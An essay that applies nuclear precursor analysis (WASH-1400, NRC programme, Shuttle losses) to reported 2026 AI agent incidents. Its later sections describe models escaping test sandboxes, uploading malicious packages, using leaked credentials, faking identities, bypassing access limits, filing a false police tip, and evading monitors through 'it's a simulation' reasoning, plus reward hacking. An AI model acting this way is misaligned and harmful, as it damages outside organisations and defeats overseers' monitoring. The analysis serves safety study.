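The regulator accepted the Lewis findings and stopped treating the overall risk figures as reliable. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits the accident with reviving the method, because WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important causes of a melt, and both had occurred. Months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator gave these causes too little attention in its research.

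### The prediction and the record

Reactors have now run long enough that researchers can compare predicted and actual core melts, although they disagree about how many have occurred. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, quote a 2008 US industry estimate of about 2×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one melt in 50,000 reactor-years. Worldwide, there had been ten melts in 14,500 reactor-years, or one in 1,450 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, put the observed rate at one in 3,704 reactor-years, and Raju gives two figures in between.

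| Source | Melts counted | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10, with Fukushima as one | 14,500 | 1 in 1,450 |
| Raju | 8, with Fukushima as three | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |
| Raju | 6, with Fukushima as one | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4, with Fukushima as one | 14,766 | About 1 in 3,700 |

The operating times are almost the same, so the differences come from the accident counts. Rose and Sweeting point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no public list of accidents, so researchers have to assemble their own. In a companion chapter, *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, they leave out military and experimental reactors. Raju leaves those out too, but includes two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, one of which melted only 50 kilograms of fuel. Rose and Sweeting instead include a 1967 accident at Dumfries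 in Scotland. Only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima are on both lists.

At Fukushima, three reactors melted down after one tsunami. Rose and Sweeting count them as one accident because their statistics assume independent events. Raju counts three because each reactor contributes its own operating years to the total. Three is the better count for checking a prediction about the average reactor, but treating the meltdowns as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

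The definition of an accident matters even more. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) gives a 14% chance of an accident somewhere in the world within five years at the most severe of the seven levels on the international scale, and a 67% chance of one at level four or above.

By the counts in the table, melts have been about five to 14 times as frequent as one in 20,000. Rose and Sweeting's 95% confidence interval, from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548, excludes that figure. However, WASH-1400 concerned US water-cooled reactors, and most of the melts happened elsewhere, some in reactors of quite different designs. US power reactors had one melt, at Three Mile Island, in 3,731 reactor-years. At a rate of one in 20,000, the chance of at least one melt in that time is about 17%, so the US record does not refute that rate. At 95% confidence, the US record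 alone is compatible with any rate from about one in 670 to one in 150,000.

Raju tested much bolder claims, which manufacturers had made for new designs. Areva estimated about seven core-damage accidents in ten million reactor-years for its EPR reactor. Raju treated all accident rates as equally plausible beforehand and updated that belief on eight melts in *T* = 15,247 reactor-years. For a very low claimed rate *r*, the probability that the true rate is no higher than *r* is then approximately

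(*rT*)⁹/9!

For the EPR, *rT* is about 0.011, so at the claimed rate the industry would have had about a hundredth of an accident in its whole history. The formula gives a probability of about 5×10⁻²⁴, or 3×10⁻¹⁸ if Fukushima counts as one accident.

This rules out such a low rate for the reactors that have operated so far, but it is much weaker evidence about the EPR, which is a new design. Raju also allowed for safety improving over time, which raised the probability for the EPR to about 3×10⁻¹⁶. That calculation assumed that safety had improved at most fiftyfold, while Areva's figure is more than 700 times lower than the observed rate. The assumption therefore excluded most of the improvement Areva claimed. The record gives good reason to distrust the method that produced Areva's figure, but it is not enough to determine the true rate.

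Some absolute estimates fail much sooner. Raju notes that Boeing expected the batteries of its 787 airliner to vent smoke once in ten million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000.

### Fukushima and the thirteen generators

The Fukushima complex had 13 backup diesel generators to power its cooling systems if the grid failed, and the tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled 12 of them at once. Raju supposes that each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year. If they failed independently, the chance of losing exactly 12 in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

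This could have happened even if each generator was reliable. If a wave high enough to flood them all arrives once in 1,000 years (an invented figure), the yearly chance of losing them together is at least one in 1,000, however well each one performs in tests. Adding generators that the same wave would flood cannot bring the chance below that. A fault tree can include the flood as a single event that leads to every generator's failure, but only if the analyst thinks of it. The analyst must then estimate how often such a wave arrives, perhaps from a record shorter than the interval between waves.

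Shared causes may also help explain why the worst accidents have been more common than expected. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares predicted losses with those from 99 nuclear events between 1952 and 2009. Very large losses were extremely rare in the predictions, but the recorded losses had a much fatter tail. Events costing over a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as predicted.

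### What the estimates are good for

Defenders of the method reply that accidents at old plants are a poor guide to the risk at current ones. Most of the core melts came early in the industry's history, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that a model with a falling accident rate gives about one melt in 31,000 reactor-years for 2011, close to the industry's own estimate. But the trend is based on so few accidents that adding Fukushima more than tripled the model's estimate.

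Records of smaller accidents offer more data, but studies of them have reached different conclusions. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign of learning, depending on which list they used. Researchers at the University of Sussex and ETH Zurich analysed more than 200 accidents and found that accidents had become much less frequent, but still warned that another disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima might come sooner than the public expects. A fall in minor accidents is therefore weak evidence of an equal fall in the largest ones.

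A worldwide average may also be badly wrong for any one plant. In the early US and German studies that Rose and Sweeting list, the estimated melt frequencies range from four in a million to 340 in a million per reactor-year. This spread is a fair reason to analyse each plant separately, but it also counts against extending the results from two plants to 100, as Rasmussen's team did.

The best argument for fault trees is that they rank weak points better than they estimate absolute frequencies. If every estimate is ten times too low, the ranking stays the same. At one of the two plants in WASH-1400, the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. Lewis and colleagues reported that by 1978 engineers had dealt with it at the reactors concerned. The engineers didn't need to know whether the overall risk was one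 in 20,000 or one in 2,000. However, the ranking omits any cause that nobody has put in the tree.

Regulators use both the ranking and the number. Raju reports that the US regulator's goals are estimated frequencies below one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in a million for a large release. India's guidelines for new plants suggest a stricter limit of one in 100,000 for core damage. A plant meets these risk thresholds by calculation, because its operating record is far too short to demonstrate them. Lewis and colleagues had warned against using the absolute figures uncritically in regulation.

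Fault trees can also be used to analyse failures that have already happened. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency cooling pump that is found to have been broken for some time. An analyst can mark the pump as failed in the tree and calculate how much closer the plant was to a meltdown. Lewis and colleagues had asked for near-accidents to be analysed this way, and their advice led to the US precursor programme.

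## Near-accidents at US reactors and the precursor programme

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in June 1979, three months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its analysts estimate how close each near-accident, or precursor, brought a plant to a meltdown.

### From event reports to an accident rate

US plants must report to the regulator when certain things go wrong. Analysts first discard reports of minor faults, about 85% of the total according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The rest mostly concern losses of outside power, leaks of cooling water and failures of emergency equipment.

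The analysts place each of these events on an event tree for the plant. They mark everything that failed as failed and give the remaining safeguards their usual chance of failing, even if those safeguards worked during the event. The result is the conditional accident probability, the estimated chance that the event would have ended in reactor core damage.

Sometimes emergency equipment is found broken when nothing else is wrong. Analysts then need the chance that an emergency would have occurred while it was broken. Suppose a monthly test reveals a broken pump. Nobody knows when it failed, so an analyst might assume it was out of order for half the month. If an emergency that needs the pump occurs once a year on average, the chance of one in those 15 days is about 4%. If the backup fails one time in 1,000, the conditional accident probability is 0.04 × 0.001, or one in 25,000.

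Two faults that look minor in separate reports can be dangerous together. Analysts therefore search up to a year of a plant's other reports for periods when two pieces of equipment were out of order at the same time. They can still miss some of these overlaps, because plants do not usually have to report the failure of one unit in a system that has several.

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its conditional accident probability is at least about one in a million. It calls a precursor important at one in 10,000 or more, and significant at one in 1,000 or more.

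These probabilities can also give an accident rate, by reasoning that Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) set out in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. The expected number of accidents is a sum over every dangerous condition that might arise:

expected accidents = Σ P(condition arises) × P(accident, given the condition)

Nobody can list all the conditions or say how likely each one is. However, the conditions that did arise are a sample, and the likelier ones turn up in it more often. Adding up the conditional accident probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for the recorded events therefore approximates the whole sum. Dividing by the reactor-years of operation, *T*, gives the rate:

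accident rate ≈ (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ)/*T*

Take an invented fleet of 100 reactors that runs for ten years, or 1,000 reactor-years, without a meltdown.

| Precursor | Number of events | Conditional accident probability | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup generator found broken in a test | 40 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0004 |
| Outside power lost and one generator fails | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
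| Normal and emergency water supplies both fail for a time | 1 | 1 in 20 | 0.05 |

The sum is 0.0604, so the precursors give an estimated rate of about one meltdown in 17,000 reactor-years. This is about 50 times lower than the zero-failure bound from the same record, which is one in 330. But most of the estimate comes from a single event. If another analyst gave that event a probability of one in 200 instead of one in 20, the estimated rate would fall to one in 65,000.

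The estimate still depends on a model. Operating experience shows how often near-accidents occur, but in a fleet with no meltdowns, nobody has observed the final steps from a near-accident to a meltdown, so the probabilities of those steps have to come from the event tree.

### The 1982 study

Minarick and Kukielka published the programme's first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). Working at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, reviewed 529 in detail and classed 169 as precursors. Fifty-two of the precursors were significant, and human error played a part in about 38% of those.

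The precursor programme estimated that severe core damage occurred between 1.7 and 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years, or once every 220 to 590 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had put the rate of core melts at one in 20,000 reactor-years. Severe core damage is a slightly broader category than a melt, but that could not explain a rate 34 to 90 times higher.

Three events dominated the estimate. The core had partly melted at Three Mile Island, so the study gave that event a probability of 1. It gave about 0.4 to a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which started when an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle ignited the plant's electrical cables. It gave 0.25 to a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, where a power supply failed and cut off the normal flow of water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Faulty instruments wrongly showed that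 the generators held enough water, so the operators were slow to start the emergency supply and the generators boiled dry.

*Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) lists the 26 largest conditional probabilities in the study it reviews. They add up to about 1.9. Dividing that by the 432 reactor-years the plants had run gives 4.4 per 1,000 reactor-years, close to the top of the study's range. Three Mile Island accounts for more than half of the sum, the Browns Ferry fire and Rancho Seco together for another third, and the other 23 events for about an eighth.

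Assigning Three Mile Island a probability of 1 is debatable. A relief valve stuck open there and let cooling water escape. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the valve might have closed, and the same initial trouble would then have ended harmlessly, so they conclude that a probability of 1 is too high. An earlier event supports this conclusion. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, but the core survived. The NRC puts the conditional accident probability of that event at one in 1,000. Giving Three Mile Island a probability of one in ten would lower the estimated rate from 4.4 to 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years.

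The 1977 event at Davis-Besse included part of the sequence that occurred in the Three Mile Island accident 18 months later, but an analyst at the time might have given it only a one in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. A low conditional probability may mean that the plant was safe, or that the analyst had not considered what the operators might do next.

William Cottrell, who ran the Oak Ridge centre, asked in the preface whether anyone could say that, in early 1979, accidents like Three Mile Island were to be expected once every four years, or once every 100. He thought the study's rate might be two or three times too low, or ten to 100 times too high. Simple counting leaves a similar range, since one accident in 432 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about one in 17,000 reactor-years to one in 78.

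### The factor of thirty

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry set up after Three Mile Island, published its own analysis in September 1982 and concluded that the precursor study's rate was 30 times too high. Its reviewers objected that the event trees were too general to represent the equipment at particular plants, that some of the events were not really precursors, and that the study gave operators too little credit for improvising.

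Two competent teams differed widely in their analyses of the Browns Ferry fire. The fire disabled the emergency pumps that force water into a reactor at high pressure. The operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure so that weaker pumps could supply the water. The valves later failed shut, and it took about three and a half hours to get them working again. Basin and colleagues compared the two teams' probabilities for each step.

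| Failure | 1982 study | Industry institute |
|---|---|---|
| No high-pressure water | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Pressure cannot be lowered | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| No low-pressure water | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Whole event ends in core damage | 0.39 | Less than 0.004 |

The two teams used similar event trees, but their estimates differed about a hundredfold. Much depended on improvisation by workers, who could, for example, have restored one cooling system by fitting a short piece of pipe stored nearby. No statistics existed on how often people would manage that during a fire.

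Basin's team worked for Science Applications, the contractor that had done much of the 1982 study, so it was not neutral, but it accepted much of the criticism. It noted that the institute's probabilities were lower for every event but one, and attributed this to a consistent difference in outlook between the two groups. It recommended using the study's overall rate only as an indicator of past performance, to compare with the same calculation for later years.

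The institute's own figure had problems too. In *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (1983), Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, explained that the institute had included reactor-years up to 1982 but no precursors from after 1979. Adding years of operation without looking for the near-accidents in them lowers the rate. The institute had also assumed that repairs made since Three Mile Island were effective, which is reasonable for estimating the risk in 1982 but cannot show that the estimate for the 1970s was wrong.

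Minogue trusted precursor analysis most for identifying dangerous events, and thought the 52 significant precursors were a defensible list of the most serious events among the 19,400 reports. He trusted it less for finding accidents that existing risk assessments had missed. The event at Rancho Seco, where the emergency water eventually cooled the reactor too fast, arguably belonged to a class of accident that nobody had modelled. He trusted it least for estimating accident rates, and called the frequency of severe core damage the least reliable of them.

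His general reason was that each step further along an event tree is more "the product of analytical extrapolation rather than the product of observation". Plants lose outside power often enough for analysts to count the losses. They seldom lose all their emergency water as well, and the study based its failure rate for one such system on eight events. Core damage comes at the end of the tree, where almost everything is calculated. The precursor study and the Reactor Safety Study also disagree more at each of these steps.

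| Quantity | Precursor study | Reactor Safety Study | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power, per reactor-year | 0.041 | 0.04 | About 1 |
| Failure of emergency water to the steam generators, per demand | 1 in 900 | 1 in 27,000 | 30 |
| Core damage or melt, per reactor-year | 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 | 1 in 20,000 | 34 to 90 |

After the criticism, the study's team lowered its range slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. The risk assessments published by then averaged about 0.3 per 1,000, but Minogue thought the remaining gap was smaller than it looked, because he considered the precursor results consistent with that average if one left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. The other 23 events on Basin's list do give about 0.55 per 1,000. But repairing the causes of the three worst events isn't enough to justify leaving them out, since an industry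 could then remove every accident from its record in the same way. Leaving them out is fair only if engineers have made those causes almost impossible and no unforeseen cause remains that could produce an equally bad event.

### Precursors since 1980

A provisional count for 1980 and 1981 gave about 0.25 per 1,000 reactor-years, roughly a tenth of the earlier rate. Minogue believed that safety had probably improved but would not say by how much. Wheatley and colleagues later applied the method to the whole US record and found that the rate had fallen about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They concluded that current US plants probably suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, which agrees with the plants' own risk assessments.

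This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two estimates are not independent. The NRC calculates conditional accident probabilities with the same kind of event trees and fault trees as the plants. If both sets of trees leave out a common cause, both estimates will be too low. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of the notable US precursors from 2000 to 2010. They also warn that their estimate may miss the risk from very rare events beyond what a plant was designed to survive, such as the tsunami at Fukushima.

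Wheatley and colleagues pool data from many reactors, an approach some engineers reject because every plant is different. Wheatley's group replies that most plants belong to the same generation and share a few designs and suppliers, and that every major accident had a forerunner somewhere.

According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), the NRC received 165 event reports in 2024 and examined 24 of them closely. Nine were precursors, and inspectors found a tenth that had not led to a report. There were 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began.

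Two of the 74 events, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. The total is as concentrated in a few events as it was in 1982, and one more event of that size would raise it by about a third. Hunter found no significant trend in the total risk and took the flat or falling precursor rates as a sign that safety programmes were working. The figures are consistent with that, but a moderate rise in risk could not be detected from a total that depends so heavily on two events.

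The reports are more useful for finding specific weaknesses. Emergency diesel generator failures caused 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, matching the highest three-year count in the programme's history. The ten-year trend, however, is not statistically significant.

Identifying a weakness does not guarantee that anyone will correct it. The Davis-Besse plant had seven significant precursors between 1977 and 2002. In the last, workers found that the lid of the reactor vessel had deteriorated around cracked nozzles, and the NRC estimated the event's conditional accident probability at six in 1,000. By then, the programme had been running for more than 20 years and had ranked the plant's six earlier precursors.

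No US plant had another significant precursor between then and the end of 2024. The NRC released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* on 16 June 2026. The agency also uses precursors in decisions about inspections. It reviewed them, among other data, before revising its inspection programme, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In 2025 the agency had already reduced inspection hours by telling inspectors to check the minimum number of items. Since inspectors find some precursors that plants do not report, fewer inspections could lower the number of recorded precursors without making any reactor safer.

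### The Space Shuttle

NASA also had a long record of near-accidents with the Space Shuttle, but its managers took the safe landings as evidence that the damage was tolerable.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the Shuttle's booster rockets. After several flights, engineers who recovered the boosters from the sea found that hot gas had eroded the rings. In one case the gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. In January 1986 a leaking joint destroyed Challenger 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

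The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its 1986 report, he attacked the claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three. He argued that if a bridge is meant to carry a load without damage and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant that something was happening that the engineers did not understand.

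A precursor analyst would have asked what could make the erosion worse. The commission found one answer, low temperature, in NASA's own data. All four earlier launches with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. Challenger's joints were near freezing. Engineers and managers discussed temperature the night before the launch, but they compared only the flights with damage, which made the pattern hard to see.

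Much the same happened with foam insulation, which broke off the Shuttle's fuel tank on most flights and often hit the spacecraft. Because the spacecraft always survived these hits, managers gradually began to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In January 2003 a large piece broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and the spacecraft disintegrated on its return, killing another crew of seven. Investigators found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights.

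Those six safe returns were very weak evidence that the Shuttle could survive such a loss of foam. The zero-failure bound for six trials is 39%, so the record was compatible with losing the spacecraft on more than one in three such occasions. Managers could reach a more reassuring conclusion because nobody required them to assign a probability to each event. They also had a launch schedule to keep, whereas the NRC's commissioners had insisted that the people analysing reactor events stay independent of those who license reactors.

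Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to lose the Shuttle. Working engineers estimated about one in 100, and managers one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. For main engine failure alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated one in 10,000 and NASA's engineers one in 300, while NASA's managers again said one in 100,000.

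The most useful figure came from a safety officer who had counted the failures of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Many of the failures were on early flights of new designs, so he thought one in 50 was a fairer rate for a mature rocket, and that special care might reduce it to one in 100.

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, or about one per 68 flights. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39% at the engineers' rate. Two losses in 135 flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about one in 560 to one in 19. That range excludes the managers' figure and includes the engineers', though it is too wide to show that the engineers were exactly right.

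## The 2026 AI agent incidents read as precursors

AI developers began to report near-accidents in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September.

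In each test, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. It told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

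The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its test agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

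In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder misbehaviour on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data access. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

None of these events was a catastrophe. Each counts as a precursor only if it would have become a catastrophe had more safeguards failed, so an analyst has to start with the safeguards.

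### One incident step by step

In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 was being tested when it uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers install software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

The triggering event was the start of a hacking exercise on a machine with an open internet connection. An event tree would start there and go through each safeguard in turn.

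| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Failed because of a configuration error |
| Instructions naming the permitted targets | Absent |
| The model's own restraint | Failed |
| Filters that block hacking in released models | Switched off for the test |
| Live monitoring of the test | Absent |
| The repository's security checks | Removed the package within an hour |
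| Precautions on the machines that installed it | Failed on one of 15 |
| Time limit on the session | Ended the run while the model was preparing another package |

Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. For a catastrophe to happen, the package would have had to stay available until ordinary organisations installed it, including some that run essential services. The model would then have had to use its access to do serious damage before anyone stopped it.

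The next step is to estimate the probability that each remaining safeguard would fail. Suppose that three independent safeguards remained, and that a catastrophe would have required all three to fail. If each fails one time in ten, the conditional accident probability is one in 1,000, which the US nuclear regulator would call significant. The probability rises to one in eight if each fails half the time. Both failure rates are invented, and the incident provides no evidence for choosing between them.

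### Where the calculation stops

Nuclear analysts agree that their event trees end in core damage. For an AI agent loose on the internet, one analyst might end the tree with the shutdown of a hospital network and another with a model that nobody can switch off. Different safeguards protect against these outcomes, and the same incident would have a different probability of leading to each.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but by September it had found that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing with the task. The event tree depends on which failure was the main problem. If it was the open connection, closing it removes most of the risk, but if it was the model, the same thing could happen wherever a model has legitimate internet access.

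There are no established failure rates for the safeguards either. When Anthropic tested how its monitors would have handled the incidents, one that reviews records after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. With that reasoning removed from the record, the monitor flagged about half. The model's own restraint had failed because of the same bad argument, which makes this a common-cause failure. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would underestimate the chance of both safeguards failing together.

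Results also varied by incident. A filter that checks each action before an agent carries it out would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 case, but only 7% in a case involving an internal research model.

It is also hard to count the runs in which an incident could have happened. AISI ran its exercise 43 times with Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine runs with unauthorised actions. Anthropic's first review of its own tests covered 141,006 runs. After finding that this review had missed some, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security.

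| Search | Runs with an incident | Runs searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| AISI's tests, all models | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's first review | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The highest rate is about 14 million times the lowest. To reconcile the two rates, an analyst would need to know in how many runs a model had both a reason to attack an outside system and a way to reach one, and nobody has published that number.

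The AISI figure has the clearest denominator, but it is imprecise. If the runs were independent, nine out of 43 would give a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 36% for the underlying rate. The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Developers replace AI models much faster than utilities replace reactors. By September, Anthropic was testing a successor, Mythos 5.1. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Within months, then, even an exact incident rate for Mythos 5 would have been a poor estimate of the next model's rate.

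### Tests with a known denominator

Unlike most incident reports, simulated tests include the total number of runs, so the rate of harmful actions can be calculated. Anthropic put eight Claude models through its simulated hacking exercise, and the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12% for Sonnet 5 to 82% for Mythos 5.

A nearly sevenfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rates are less reliable. Anthropic warns that they are probably higher than a test with fixed conditions would give, because its automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour. The company also does not know how often the test conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in real use.

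The exercise cannot give the probability of a catastrophe either, because nobody knows how often such behaviour leads to something worse. A model that misbehaves seven times as often as another may be seven times as likely to cause a catastrophe, or no more likely.

### Small failures and large ones

Safety engineers have argued for almost a century about whether frequent small failures predict rare large ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. If all 330 have the same causes, people can help prevent the serious accident by studying the less serious ones and removing their causes.

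Anthropic has experimental evidence for a shared cause in AI models. It suspects that differences between its models come mainly from reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to get a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Its researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in conditions that encouraged reward hacking, then tested it and eight ordinary Claude models in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the ordinary models carried out the attack, but the specially trained one did in 38% of runs, so learning to cheat had made a much more serious kind of misbehaviour more likely.

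The cause may also extend beyond one company. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

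The main objection is that the largest accidents often have different causes from the small ones, so preventing small accidents may do little to prevent the largest. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken a declining rate of personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls, for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

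Some of Anthropic's own results support this objection. The only solution to the hacking exercise lay outside the permitted systems. The company also gave the same eight models coding tasks they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, the sealed environment where a model works.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
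|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking exercises. Across the eight models, the correlation between the rankings on these two measures is exactly zero, so using the sandbox test to predict the order in the hacking exercise would have been no better than guessing. Eight models are too few to rule out a connection, and Anthropic warns that the results depend on how its automated tester built each scenario.

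Models that showed more of the mild form of a fault did not always show more of the severe form either. During late training, Anthropic flagged mild self-serving reasoning in 2.0% of Mythos 5's attempts at tasks and 2.5% of Mythos 5.1's, but Mythos 5 scored much worse than Mythos 5.1 in tests designed to provoke the severe form. Anthropic concluded that the relationship between the two forms was unclear.

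The reward hacking experiment shows that a small failure and a large one can share a cause, but not that the large failure will be rare whenever the small one is. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but a low rate is weak evidence of safety, and weaker still for accidents that do not involve cheating.

### Incidents that nobody reports

The precursor method also needs a fairly complete record. If a company records only half its near-accidents, the sum of their conditional probabilities will probably be too low, and the unrecorded ones may be the most dangerous.

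On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model had been asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police had not noticed the tip themselves, and they complained that nobody had told them for months (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026).

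More serious events also went unnoticed. The fourth of Anthropic's break-ins happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. When Anthropic disclosed the first three, neither of the two victims it had managed to reach had detected the intrusion.

The law does little to fill these gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful AI models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law does not cover a false tip that ends up in a spam folder, and it probably does not cover the break-ins, since they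 injured nobody.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines these by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The cybersecurity category might cover the break-ins but is unlikely to cover the false tip.

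US nuclear plants, by contrast, have to report many equipment faults that harmed nobody. Under rules that start from actual harm, companies will report accidents but not most near-accidents. Deadlines that run from discovery also put no pressure on a company to look for incidents. SB 53 keeps the reports confidential, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027, so outside researchers could not use them to calculate a rate.

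Incomplete reporting also distorts trends. Disclosures multiplied between July and October 2026 partly because OpenAI's announcement had prompted other developers to search their records, so the number would have risen even if the models' behaviour had stayed the same. It may now fall even if their behaviour doesn't improve. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a sensible precaution, but it means those evaluations will record no misuse of real websites, even by a model that would misuse them if it had access.

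### Weaknesses, trends and absolute rates

The incidents are most useful for ranking weaknesses. Anthropic's and AISI's cases share several weaknesses: an open internet connection, no clear statement of which systems were off limits, and tasks that sometimes had no permitted solution. The internet connection deserves attention first because without it none of the attacks could have reached an outside system.

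Better instructions would have helped less. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points close to harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were permitted. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. A rule given at the start of a run of thousands of steps may therefore have little effect by the end.

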